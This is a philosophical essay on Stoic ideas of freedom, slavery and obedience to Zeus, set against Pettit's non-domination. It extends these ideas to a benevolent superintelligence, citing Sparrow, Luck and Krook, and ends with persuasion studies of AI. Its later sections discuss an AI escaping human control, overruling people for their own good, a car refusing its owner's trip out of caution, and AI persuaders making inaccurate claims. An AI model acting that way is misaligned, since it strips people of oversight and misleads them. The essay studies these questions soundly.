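Epictetus understands that people can be subject to a power even when nobody is using it. He compares the man who feels free because nothing has threatened him yet to a slave at the Saturnalia. In *Discourses* 4.1 he also says that nobody would call a tame lion free when its owner feeds it and leads it about, and that the more comfortably it lives, the more of a slave it is. Pettit could have used the same example, but he wants to take away the owner's power, while Epictetus tells people to stop caring about anything the owner can give or withhold.

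Diogenes the Cynic shows how different these remedies are. According to Epictetus, when the pirates put Diogenes up for sale, he looked for a slave to buy him, not a master. He immediately began to criticize his buyer's clothes and haircut and to tell him how to bring up his children. Epictetus thinks he was right, because someone who knows how to live should give the orders, as the helmsman does on a ship. Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Diogenes certainly looked his buyer in the eye. But Pettit notes that an unfree person who has good reason to be afraid may still be fearless out of courage and defiance. The buyer could have had Diogenes flogged, and Diogenes kept his privileges because the buyer was willing to put up with him.

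The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the main wrong in relationships where one person has power over another is that one ranks as the other's inferior. As Pettit reads him, this inferiority depends partly on how the people involved act and feel, so the weaker person may be able to undo it by refusing to submit. Diogenes arguably did this, though his refusal could not end his buyer's power over him.

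Epictetus would reply that nobody ever has good reason to be afraid, since a flogging is not an evil. If so, every wise person passes Pettit's test, enslaved or free. This reply is only as strong as the Stoic theory of value. It also doesn't address permission, since even someone who doesn't mind being flogged may need his owner's permission to visit his wife.

Other philosophers dispute Pettit's account of the kindly master. In *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Goldwater (2020) argues that even this master interferes with his slaves, because being a slave already involves interference. A prison wall likewise interferes with a prisoner whether or not he pushes against it. Otherwise he could free himself by sitting still. Gädeke objects that if the bare capacity to interfere were enough, the definition would cover far too much. Any strong man in an alley has that capacity, but the law also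 backs an owner's power. Neither objection helps Epictetus, since neither philosopher thinks that a slave could change her legal position by changing what she wants.

### What good did Helvidius do?

The best reply to the charge of submission comes from the same Epictetus who gave up the donkey. His hero Helvidius Priscus, forbidden by Vespasian to attend the senate, said that he would attend and speak, and that the emperor could kill him for it. Epictetus asks what good one man did by this, and answers that he was like the purple in a cloak, which is beautiful and sets an example to the rest. Another senator would have thanked the emperor for excusing him. But Vespasian would never have needed to forbid that man to attend, since he would have sat there like a statue or said what he knew the emperor wanted to hear.

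When Domitian banished the philosophers, some shaved off their beards to hide their profession. Epictetus imagines being ordered to do the same and refusing because he is a philosopher. "Then I will take off your head," the other man says, and Epictetus answers, "If that will do you any good, take it."

The man who says this does not think he should always do as he is told. He gives up the donkey because it is an external, but he won't give up his integrity. Taylor reads Epictetus as calling for independence, and connects him with John Stuart Mill's contempt for people who let the world choose their plan of life for them. Emperors seem to have noticed this side of Stoicism too, since they banished its teachers, and rulers don't usually banish people who make their subjects easier to govern.

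Stoic indifference also weakens a master's threats, and he governs mostly by threats he seldom has to carry out. If a slave doesn't mind the whip, the master must use force every time or give up. But he may not need her to obey. He can kill her in front of the others, who are still afraid to die. Vespasian eventually had Helvidius killed and ruled until his own death.

Helvidius also sat in the senate, so his refusal was public, and people remembered it. He could say exactly which duty he was performing. A kitchen slave who refused an order had no office to appeal to, and probably nobody would have written down what she said.

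### Three slaves in one household

Suppose a Roman household includes an attendant who has come to love pleasing her mistress, a bookkeeper who does his work but will not lie, and a farm foreman who is secretly organizing a revolt.

The attendant is proud of knowing what her mistress wants before she asks. The American philosopher Thomas Hill described someone similar in "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973). His "Deferential Wife" wears the clothes her husband likes, gives up her friends when he wants to move, and hardly forms any wishes of her own. She agrees that women are men's equals, and she is happy. Hill thinks she is still servile, because she doesn't give enough weight to her own moral rights. A person who defers for a good reason, such as feeding her family, is not servile if she knows what she is owed and takes it seriously.

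Epictetus would also find fault with the attendant, but for a different reason. She needs her mistress's approval, so she calls her "Mistress" sincerely, and a cold look can spoil her day. Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century advocate of women's rights, thought such dependence damages character. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Freedom And Equality*, she says wives who depend absolutely on their husbands will be "cunning, mean, and selfish". The attendant's gift for reading moods may be the beginning of the same damage.

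Suppose Epictetus cured her of caring about her mistress's approval. She now serves calmly, because someone has to do the work, and no longer cares much whether she is free, since freedom is an external. Epictetus would be pleased, but Hill might call her servile because she still puts a low value on her right to live her own life. A Stoic would have to answer that she should care about her freedom because it is unjust to keep it from her, even though losing it does her no harm. That answer is consistent with Stoicism, but she would not learn it from the daily exercises with pots and cups.

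The bookkeeper is much closer to what Epictetus wanted, because he would rather take a whipping than swear that an innocent slave had stolen the silver. In *Discourses* 4.1, a tyrant orders a philosopher to say something shameful, and the philosopher asks for time to consider. Epictetus scorns him for this, since a man who has spent years learning that betraying a friend is an evil, and that death and prison are not, has nothing to consider. Some Stoics failed this test badly. Under Nero, the Stoic Egnatius Celer gave evidence that helped to destroy Barea Soranus, his friend and former pupil.

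An enslaved Stoic refuses some of his owners' orders, and his refusal may save someone's life. Otherwise he is an ideal slave from their point of view, because he keeps honest accounts and doesn't complain. If every slave had behaved this way, Roman owners would have had less help committing crimes, but their estates would have been easier to run.

The foreman is planning a revolt, which Epictetus never discusses. He has sounded out forty people, hidden some tools to use as weapons and chosen a night. A Stoic could not condemn him just for wanting a different life, because it is reasonable to prefer liberty. He also does not owe his owner obedience simply because the law requires it. Epictetus would ask about his motives. If he wants revenge, or hopes to own the estate himself, he has only become a slave to those desires instead. If he is acting because his companions are being wronged and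 he has a real chance of stopping it, he seems to be doing what a just and brave person would do.

### Acting together

The Stoic account of justice can give the foreman a reason to revolt, as well as permission. Cicero blames anyone who could prevent an injustice and doesn't. If Cicero is right, and enslaving people is unjust, the foreman has a reason to act however little he minds his own situation. His belief in inner freedom may give him the courage to act, but it would also help him endure staying where he is.

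At least one Stoic joined an uprising in which slaves took part. Blossius of Cumae had advised the Roman reformer Tiberius Gracchus. After Tiberius's enemies killed him in 133 BCE, Blossius went to Asia Minor to join Aristonicus, who was fighting Rome for the throne of Pergamum and promised freedom to slaves who followed him. When the revolt failed, Blossius killed himself. The ancient accounts do not say that Stoicism led him there, and Aristonicus may have freed slaves mainly because he needed soldiers. But Blossius evidently didn't think his philosophy required him to stay out of the revolt.

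The duty to prevent injustice also depends on whether a revolt can succeed. After Spartacus's defeat in 71 BCE, the Romans crucified about six thousand captured rebels along the road from Capua to Rome. The foreman may reasonably decide that a revolt by forty people with farm tools would only get everyone killed. In that case the advice about the donkey is good for all of them, but it would stop being good if the neighbouring estates were ready to rise too.

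A strict Stoic would struggle to recruit enslaved people for a revolt. He could honestly tell them that their owner is wronging them and that together they can stop him, but not that slavery is ruining their lives, which most of them believe and which would make them take the risk. He would also have to discourage their anger. Seneca wrote a treatise arguing that anger is never useful and that a good man would defend his own father without it. Perhaps a wise person could, but few rebels are wise, and Douglass could hardly have fought Covey without anger. Training that rids people of fear may also rid them of the grief and anger that lead them to rebel.

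Epictetus comes closest to collective resistance when he quotes a letter from Diogenes to the king of Persia. Diogenes tells the king that he can no more enslave the Athenians than he can enslave fish, because they will die as soon as he catches them. If they do, Diogenes argues, the king's preparations for war will have been useless. The argument is about a whole people, whose indifference to death could make conquest pointless. But it works only if nearly everyone is willing to die, and their deaths would deprive the king only of his profit.

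His other examples are of individuals who act alone. When a lion approaches, he says, the bull knows its own strength and steps forward to protect the herd. The bull at least resists for the sake of others, though the herd takes no part. In *Discourses* 4.1 he compares life to a road full of robbers, on which a careful traveller waits to join the escort of an ambassador or a governor. Epictetus looks for an equally safe companion through life. He rejects the rich man, the consul and Caesar, since any of them may turn on him or need help himself, and decides that only God is safe. Epictetus doesn't consider whether the travellers could protect one another.

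## Obedience to Zeus and equality with a greater mind

In *Discourses* 4.1, Epictetus describes a traveller who finds that only God is a safe companion, but who must submit to God in return for that protection. Epictetus says he has put his own impulses under God's orders, so if God wants him to have a fever or be on the rack, he wants it too. He says this makes him free, although he sounds more submissive than the consul he called a slave earlier in the same talk for saying "Master" and meaning it.

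The claim follows from his definition of a free person as someone who lives as he wishes. Zeus wills everything that happens, so someone who wants whatever Zeus wants is never disappointed. But a slave who wanted everything his owner wanted would rarely be disappointed either. Zeus may be a safer companion than Caesar, but that doesn't show that a follower of Zeus is free.

### What God has lent

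Epictetus says a person can find out what God wants by looking at what God has given him outright and what God has kept. God gave him his will. His body, house, property, wife and children are on loan, and he should want them only in the way and for as long as God lends them.

Epictetus says that someone who resists when God takes back what he gave is a fool for fighting a stronger party, but is first of all unjust, because he received everything from another. The listener objects that his father gave him what he has. Epictetus asks who gave it to his father, and who made the sun, the crops and the seasons. He compares life to a festival that God has let us attend. When it ends, a decent guest says thank you and makes room for others. The listener would like to keep his wife and little children. Epictetus replies that they aren't his, and that if he doesn't like the terms he can leave, since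 God has no need of a spectator who complains.

Elizabeth Carter, who translated Epictetus in the eighteenth century, asked in a note whether this was really all the comfort that one of the best philosophers could offer a good man in distress. George Long answered that Epictetus was talking to people who believed in God, and that there was nothing else to say to a believer who grumbled. Plutarch had already attacked the Stoic rules on suicide in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, where he called it absurd that the Stoics could advise a perfectly happy man to kill himself and a hopelessly miserable one to stay alive.

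A worse problem for the argument from debt is that a slave born in his master's house has also received everything from someone else. His master fed him, clothed him and decided whether his mother could keep him. The master could make the speech about ungrateful guests almost word for word, yet Epictetus doesn't think the slave owes him his will. So providing for someone can't be enough to deserve this kind of obedience, even for Zeus.

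### Following willingly

Epictetus sums up the way to freedom with a prayer by Cleanthes that begins, "Lead me, O Zeus". In the fuller version that closes the *Handbook*, the speaker promises to follow without hesitation and adds that if he turns bad and refuses, he will have to follow anyway.

A slave can disobey an owner's order and change what happens, but nobody can disobey Zeus in that way. Obeying him about events means accepting what will happen anyway. But the Stoics also thought that Zeus wants people to be honest and just, and people disobey that all the time. In one talk, Epictetus proposes that his students swear never to disobey God or find fault with what he gives. He models this oath on the one by which soldiers swore to value Caesar's safety above everything. He says the soldiers swear to honour nobody above Caesar, while his students would swear to honour themselves above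 everyone.

That would be a strange thing to swear to a master unless obeying God and respecting one's own reason come to the same thing. Seneca thinks they do. He writes in *On a Happy Life* that we were born into a kingdom and that to obey God is freedom. In *On Providence*, collected in *Minor Dialogues, Together With the Dialogue on Clemency*, he denies that he is God's slave and calls himself "his willing follower". He also quotes his friend Demetrius, a Cynic, whose only complaint against the gods was that they hadn't told him sooner what they wanted, because he would have offered it before they took it.

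Seneca adds that the ruler of the universe wrote the laws of fate, decreed them once, and has always obeyed them since. This makes Zeus look less like an owner and more like a king who keeps his own laws. Pettit would still ask who enforces them. Only Zeus does, so his subjects depend entirely on his character.

### Four premises about Zeus

The Stoics believed four things about Zeus that keep obedience to him from being servile:

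1. He is wholly good.
2. Human reason is part of his reason.
3. He has handed over the will to each person, and he can't override it.
4. People can understand the order he has made.

Without the first premise, that Zeus is good, obeying him is at best prudent, like letting the soldier take the donkey. It could be much worse, because Epictetus tells his students to want what God wants, and someone who shared a cruel god's wishes would become cruel.

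The Stoics had trouble showing that Zeus was good in their own sense. Plutarch pointed out that they counted only virtue as good, yet held that the gods give people health and money but never virtue. Fools use health and money badly, so these gifts harm them. Boys-Stones (2009), in *Plutarch, De Stoicorum Repugnantiis 1048DE*, summarizes the argument as concluding that the gods benefit no one. Plutarch argues that if the gods can give virtue but don't, they aren't good, and if they can't give it, they have no way to help.

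A Stoic can reply that no one can give virtue to another. Seneca says that divine seeds are scattered in human bodies, and that a good farmer grows a crop from them while a bad one gets weeds. On this view the gods give us reason, and the rest is up to us. The reply is fair, but it conflicts with the Stoics' own rule that anything people can use badly is not a good, since people use reason badly more often than not.

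Chrysippus also had to explain why a good Zeus allows wicked people. According to Plutarch, he compared vice to a vulgar line in a comedy, which is bad in itself but adds something to the play. This is hard to accept on behalf of a person whom a wicked owner has bought. Seneca explains that God raises good people as a strict father raises his sons, but spoils bad people as a household spoils its cheeky slave-boys. He also imagines the gods watching with great joy as Cato, the republican senator, killed himself to avoid living under Julius Caesar. He suggests that they let the first wound fail so that they could see Cato do it twice. It is not obvious that people should trust a ruler who arranges ordeals because he enjoys seeing people bear them well, even if, as a Stoic may say, nothing bad happened to Cato.

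If Zeus were good but his mind had nothing in common with ours, obeying him might still be sensible, as obeying a surgeon is, but we would be doing what someone else thought best for reasons we couldn't share. The second premise, that we share Zeus's reason, is supposed to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that for Epictetus our minds are literally fragments of Zeus's mind, and that in choosing we exercise the same power that governs the universe. On this view, when I reason well I reach the conclusion Zeus reaches, so following him is following my own judgment.

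The argument doesn't really need the claim that human minds are fragments of Zeus. Two mathematicians need only recognise the same standard of correctness to accept the same proof. Neither is obeying the other, and neither has to be part of the other. Being part of something greater is also not very reassuring, since the foot in Chrysippus's example is part of a body and has to step in the mud for the body's sake.

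In the opening talk of the *Discourses*, Zeus tells Epictetus that he would have made Epictetus's little body and property free from hindrance too if that had been possible. Since it wasn't, Zeus gave him a share of the gods' own power to choose. Epictetus insists that the gods would have given us more if they could. Elsewhere he argues that if God had made the part of himself that he gave us liable to compulsion, even by God, he would no longer be God or be caring for us as he should.

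Without this premise, Zeus could make Epictetus want the rack. His agreement would then prove nothing, just as the contentment of Berlin's conditioned subjects proves nothing about their freedom. Epictetus thinks this is logically impossible, for Zeus as much as for a tyrant. But Chrysippus makes the premise look weaker. *De Stoicorum repugnantiis* quotes him as saying that not even the smallest thing can happen except according to the reason of Nature, which he identifies with Zeus, and that this covers our virtue and vice. Unlike an overseer, who can only push the cylinder, Zeus gave it its shape, so he may never have to override a will if he settled beforehand what kind of will it would be.

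**An order people can understand.** If nobody could understand what Zeus was doing, nobody could distinguish his will from bad luck or from the wishes of anyone who claimed to speak for him. An owner could then tell his slaves that Zeus had put them where they were and wanted them to stay.

Chrysippus gives the slaves an answer in a remark that Epictetus quotes with approval. He says that as long as he doesn't know what is coming, he will go for the things that suit human nature, because God made him prefer them. If he knew that he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill. But people usually don't know, so a Stoic takes care of his health until he falls sick. In the same way, a slave who has been caught knows that Zeus willed his capture, but he can't know whether Zeus wills him to be a slave next year. If he escapes, Zeus will have willed that as well.

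The Stoics claim to understand Zeus's general plan but admit that they can't tell what he orders in particular cases. They trust him for the rest because he is good, but they know this mainly from the parts of the plan they think they understand. Epictetus's examples of providence include the way grass turns into milk and milk into cheese, and the beard, which lets us recognise a man from a distance. Someone who finds these examples unconvincing is being asked to take a great deal on trust.

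No human owner meets all four conditions. Even a kind owner who explains his decisions is a separate person with his own interests, so the Stoics could reject human masters and still call themselves followers of Zeus.

### "Not inferior to the gods"

The Stoics also said that a human being could be Zeus's equal. Epictetus says so in a talk about contentment, to a man who complains of being lame. He asks whether the man means to find fault with the whole world because of one poor leg, and reminds him how small a part of the universe he is. But the man is small only in body. In intelligence, Epictetus tells him, "you are not inferior to the gods", because intelligence is measured by *dogmata*, not by length or height. Carter translated *dogmata* as "principles" and Long, who admitted he could do no better, as "thoughts", but "judgments" is probably closest. For example, the judgment that betraying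 a friend is wrong is no larger in Zeus's mind than in a lame man's.

Seneca makes the point with circles in his seventy-fourth letter. A large circle has a greater area than a small one, but it isn't any rounder. Elsewhere he compares virtue to a straight carpenter's rule, which nobody can make straighter. In his view, one day of honourable life is therefore as honourable as a hundred years.

Chrysippus applied this to Zeus. In *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, Plutarch quotes a passage from Chrysippus's lost work *On Nature*, in which he says that Zeus has every right to be proud of himself and his life, and to hold his head high. Good men have the same right, in the English translation, "since they are in nothing exceeded by Jupiter". In his other polemic, Plutarch has the Stoics say that Zeus doesn't surpass a wise man named Dion in virtue and that each benefits from the other, which Plutarch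 thought outrageous.

In his seventy-third letter, Seneca borrows a similar claim from Sextius, a Roman philosopher of the first century BCE, who used to say that Jupiter was no more powerful than a good man. Jupiter has more to give, but that does not make him better, just as a bigger ship does not make one of two equally skilled pilots the better pilot. The only advantage Seneca allows Jupiter is that his goodness lasts longer.

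Most of the letter is about gratitude to the emperor. Seneca denies that philosophers are rebels who despise kings. He says they owe the ruler more than anyone else does because they make the best use of the peace he keeps, just as a merchant with a valuable cargo owes Neptune more for calm weather than a passenger does. Seneca had withdrawn from Nero's court by then and had good reason to reassure him. The letter also shows how little political equality the doctrine implied, since even a philosopher as good as Jupiter thanks Nero for leaving him alone.

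Sometimes Seneca goes further and puts the good man above God. He says that Jupiter can't use riches, while the wise man could but doesn't want to, and that God is beyond the reach of suffering, while a brave man rises above it. These contrasts are good rhetoric, but they contradict his comparisons of virtue to the circle and the carpenter's rule. If virtue has no degrees, neither Jupiter nor the wise man can have more of it than the other.

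Chrysippus and Seneca compare Zeus with the wise, but Epictetus is talking to a man who is sulking about his leg. If intelligence is measured by judgments, that man is well below the gods, because his judgments are bad. Epictetus must mean that the man has the same power of judgment as the gods and could come to use it as they do. That power is the basis of what earlier sections called worth of capacity. Epictetus goes on to ask him to place his good where he equals the gods, which the man has not yet done.

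### Whether more reason means more worth

If the ability to examine its impressions gives a being full standing, all beings that have this ability are equals, however clever they are. But if standing rises with the amount of reason, Zeus ranks above us in proportion to his greater mind.

The Stoics held that a being either has the capacity to reason or lacks it, and that a wise person's virtue is complete and can't increase. Minds differ in other ways. When someone objects that he couldn't attend to everything at once, as God is supposed to, Epictetus asks who ever told him that he had as much power as Zeus. Epictetus grants that Zeus's mind takes in far more, but he doesn't think this makes it a better mind in the sense that matters.

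He also argues that nothing could rank above reason. Reason examines everything else, so he asks what examines reason. Either it examines itself, or another reason examines it and must be examined by yet another, without end. The remaining possibility is something superior to reason, which he says is impossible, without giving an argument. At most he has shown that reason needs no outside judge. Some reasoners could still be much better than others at judging their own reasoning, as a chess grandmaster is better than a beginner at checking their own moves.

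The claim that goodness has a ceiling is easier to defend for character than for decisions. A village doctor with no laboratory might treat a feverish child as carefully as she can and still miss an infection that a far more capable mind would have seen. A Stoic can say, and it seems right, that she did everything she should have with what she could know, and that she is as good a person as the greater mind would be. But the child's parents would want the greater mind to decide. Epictetus agrees with them in principle, since he thought that Diogenes's skill in living entitled him to give orders to the man who bought him. So a greater mind might be no better than a wise person and still have a claim to be in charge.

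Plutarch used Chrysippus's own words to attack the idea that virtue has an upper limit. Chrysippus had said that it would be silly to praise a man for bravely holding out a finger or putting up with a fly bite, even though these acts came from virtue. Plutarch took this as an admission that some good deeds are better than others. Chrysippus could reply that a battle may give a brave man more to be brave about without making him any braver than he is when the fly bites him.

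Zeus's immortality is harder to reconcile with equality. Chrysippus wrote that the sun and moon will perish but Zeus is eternal. Stoic doctrine holds that this gives Zeus no advantage, because a moment of virtue is worth as much as a lifetime of it. Yet the Stoics reportedly also asked what good it would have done Lichas, whom Hercules hurled to his death, to become virtuous in mid-air. If it would have done him none, then duration matters, and an immortal mind has an enormous advantage.

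### Animals made for service

Epictetus relies on the threshold most heavily when he compares humans with animals rather than with Zeus. In *Discourses* 1.16 he asks why nature gives other animals everything their bodies need, while human beings have to make shoes, bedding and clothes. He answers that animals were made for service rather than for themselves, and that it would be a great nuisance if we had to dress and shoe the cattle. He compares them to soldiers, whose commander wants them to turn up armed and shod because he can't go round putting boots on a thousand men. Nature likewise provides animals ready for service, so one small boy with a stick can drive a whole herd.

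A mind as far above ours as ours is above a cow's could easily apply this argument to us. It might reason that humans lack the higher kind of understanding and are convenient to use, since they supply their own necessities, such as shoes.

Epictetus offers an answer in his discussion of donkeys in *Discourses* 2.8. He says that the donkey exists because people needed a back to carry things. It also had to walk, so it received the ability to use impressions. If it had also received the ability to understand them, it would reasonably have stopped obeying us and become our equal. On this account, understanding completely exempts a creature from being anyone's pack animal. Epictetus doesn't say that the exemption depends on how much the creature understands.

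So the higher mind's argument fails if that mind only reasons faster or knows more, because it then has more of what we already have enough of. The argument is harder to answer if the mind has some ability that differs from reason as reason differs from a donkey's impressions. Epictetus would say that no such mind can exist, but we may be as unable to imagine that ability as a donkey is to imagine reason.

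We still differ from the donkey, which can't be told why it should carry the load. A higher mind could tell us why it wanted our service, and we could find the reasons bad. Epictetus's Zeus gives human beings reasons, and he comes close to apologising when he explains why Epictetus's body is so easily hindered. Epictetus does think God has given us work to do. He says that if he were a nightingale, he would do a nightingale's part, but as a rational being he must sing hymns to God. He can take up that work because he understands it and thinks it right.

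Whether this would restrain a higher mind depends on what that mind thought justice required. The Stoics thought that human beings owe animals no justice because the two are too unlike, a view Diogenes Laertius attributes to Chrysippus and Posidonius. They never said how unlike two beings must be for this to hold. They chose reason as the likeness that counts, which they happened to share with Zeus but not with animals. A higher mind that chose some other likeness would be following their example, and a Stoic would have to persuade it that it had chosen the wrong one.

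Even a mind that accepted the threshold might ignore it. Epictetus's students did not doubt that their slaves could reason, since they trusted them with accounts and with teaching their children. Yet the students' families kept buying slaves, even though the argument about the donkey implies that people who can reason should not be used as beasts of burden.

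## Human worth under a benevolent superintelligence

The Stoics thought of the greater mind as a god, while some computer scientists and philosophers now expect people to build a mind greater than their own. A superintelligence would be an AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in almost every field, and many of those who worry about it ask how to make it friendly, meaning that it would care about human interests. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the hopeful case in 1970. He said that once computers got control, we would survive at their sufferance, and that if we were lucky "they might decide to keep us as pets".

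Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would be a disaster. He relies on Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used.

1. We should want to be free.
2. We are free only if nobody can interfere in our choices without our being able to check it.
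3. A superintelligence could use its intelligence to defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. So it could interfere in our choices at will, even if it was friendly and never did.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and we would not be free.
6. So we have a strong reason not to build one.

Sparrow considers several ways friendliness might block the fourth step. The machine might interfere only for our own good, but he replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask what we want and do it, as civil servants carry out a parliament's decisions. He finds some merit in this, but thinks that power leaves people free only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the ruler has to give reasons the ruled accept, and has to give way if they don't. Citizens could not overthrow a superintelligence, as they can a government in the last resort.

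The makers of a superintelligence might guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow says we would still depend on what it wanted. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. For us to be free, it would have to be unable to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would be a genuine agent. A machine with a fixed idea of our interests might also hold to it after we had changed our minds. People would also try to please the machine, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

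The third step is an assumption that Sparrow adopts from the people he criticizes, and he admits that he struggles to form an opinion about whether superintelligence is coming. His argument would not apply if humans kept a working veto. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that for now humans are domesticating AI rather than the reverse, since people decide which systems to develop and release, and consumers favour friendly ones. That is a fair description of the present, but Sparrow's argument concerns a machine that has escaped such control.

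### Luck's reply from God

Some people don't dread being a superintelligence's pet. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that we want to be the family pet "and be taken care of all the time". The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doesn't go that far, but argues that Sparrow's reasoning proves too much, because anyone who accepts it should also hope that there is no God. Every step still seems to work if we replace "a friendly superintelligence" with "God". God's goodness doesn't remove his power to interfere, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal.

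Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God must be able to intervene in the world but need never have done so. Sparrow doubts that machines unable to form bad desires can be agents. Luck replies that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that we are not agents.

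An atheist could accept the parallel and be glad that God does not exist. Luck addresses people who would like God to exist, and suggests that they give up Sparrow's first premise. Luck imagines a future in which superintelligence makes people so rich and decadent that they set out to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. They succeed if the machine can never act against human interests, but if it can, it stops them. The second future is better, although the machine in it dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be under a ruler who would interfere only when that was right. Parents have this sort of power over children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children could not get adequate care without it. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence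 would be the right kind of ruler.

The example supports much less than Luck needs. The machine stops a massacre of third parties, which a human police force could also do, and courts can check the police. A power to prevent atrocities is very different from a power over where people live and what they do all day. Readers know the machine is right because Luck says so, but the people in the story would see only a machine overruling them, just as they would if it had gone wrong. Sparrow wants people to be able to contest power because they usually can't tell whether it is right.

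### Guardians and virtuous machines

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that serves human interests perfectly and makes better decisions than we do. We would then have to choose between making worse decisions ourselves and following its advice. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control of someone's money and life choices. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years. In another of Krook's examples, a self-driving car built to prevent injuries refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet.

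Krook compares people who accept such an arrangement to the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery writers such as George Fitzhugh, and quotes Douglass's reply that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But Krook also claims that a captive "can never truly be happy", which Epictetus would deny. Epictetus would worry more about Krook's prediction that people who hand over their decisions will lose the skill of making them. He too thought that people keep an ability by using it, and he would have minded losing this one most of all.

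Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost proposes testing any much more capable authority on six points, including whether people can hold it to account and correct it, and whether it dominates them. The assumption of comparable minds matters to Sparrow's argument because citizens who contest a law have to understand it well enough to say what is wrong with it. They might be unable to do that with a superintelligence's decisions, even if it invited objections.

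Making the machine virtuous does not remove the difficulty. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a dilemma. AI systems designed to defer to human authorities would be less likely to threaten humanity as a whole, but people could more easily push them into unsafe behaviour. Highly capable systems with virtues and purposes of their own might let us flourish, but our flourishing "would not be entirely up to us". A Stoic would object that living well is always up to us, whoever is in charge.

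### What a Stoic could say

Neither Sparrow nor Luck argues from Stoicism, and no ancient Stoic imagined a ruler made by people, so we have to infer a Stoic answer from what the Stoics said about gods, emperors and animals.

A Stoic would probably reject Sparrow's second premise, because by Epictetus's definition a person who wants only what depends on their own will is free under any ruler. That reply settles little, since Sparrow could answer that this person is still under another's power, which the early Stoics themselves counted as a kind of slavery.

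The Stoics have a much stronger case about worth. Epictetus said that a donkey able to understand its impressions would be our equal, and he set no higher standard for creatures that understood more. If he was right, a superintelligence would not outrank us in worth by thinking faster or knowing more. It also could not take away our worth by ceasing to value us, because people had reason before anyone built it. An announcement that humans were now pets would misstate their worth, as did the Roman law that classed slaves with cattle.

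Sparrow thinks that people and a superintelligence could never deal with each other as equals. He is surely right about power, but a Stoic would say that they could still be equals in worth. The Stoic would also have his own objection to Minsky's picture of people kept as pets. In the Stoic view, a dog loses no standing by being owned, but a machine that kept a human being in the same way would be treating a rational creature as if she were not rational. So a ruler that was good in the Stoic sense, which includes being just, could not keep people as pets. It would have to give them reasons and take their answers seriously.

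The same test could apply to the machine. If it understood its impressions as we understand ours, it would have the worth the Stoics found in every rational being. A company that built it to obey would then be making something like a slave. Building obedient machines like those in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* might therefore prevent our subordination by subordinating the machines instead.

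Epictetus still objects to comfortable captivity. In *Discourses* 4.1, he says that the easier a tame lion's life is, the more of a slave it is, and he asks what lion with sense and reason would want to live like that. He thinks better of caged birds, because some starve themselves and the rest escape as soon as they find an opening. He concludes that only animals that will not put up with being caught are free. Wozniak's wish to be taken care of all the time is very nearly a wish for the tame lion's life.

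The passage fits awkwardly with the rest of Epictetus's philosophy, because a cage and regular meals are externals and should not make anyone more of a slave. He may mean that the contented lion has come to want what its keeper provides and has stopped using its own powers. The most important human power is judgment. This reading goes a little beyond the text, but it implies that a Stoic would object to keeping people in comfort because they learn to want that comfort and have less and less to decide.

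A Stoic would tell a person kept in comfort by a superintelligence not to grow attached to those comforts and to keep judging for herself, but he would be less likely to tell anyone to free her.

### What AI persuasion can do now

The weakest premise in the Stoic advice is that the person's judgment is still her own. Epictetus argued that nobody can make us accept what seems false to us, but a ruler that controlled what seemed true could get our assent without doing that. People now hold long conversations with AI systems about politics, health and their marriages, and researchers have begun to measure the effects.

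In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models. Each model tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. The most effective strategy was to tell the model to supply many facts, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or by more than 26 if they had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

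A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with expert human persuaders. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

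The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Epictetus told students not to accept an impression until they had examined it, but someone who receives dozens of factual claims in a quarter of an hour cannot examine them all. Still, the results don't fit hurry as the main explanation. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human debaters' effect.

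Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect.

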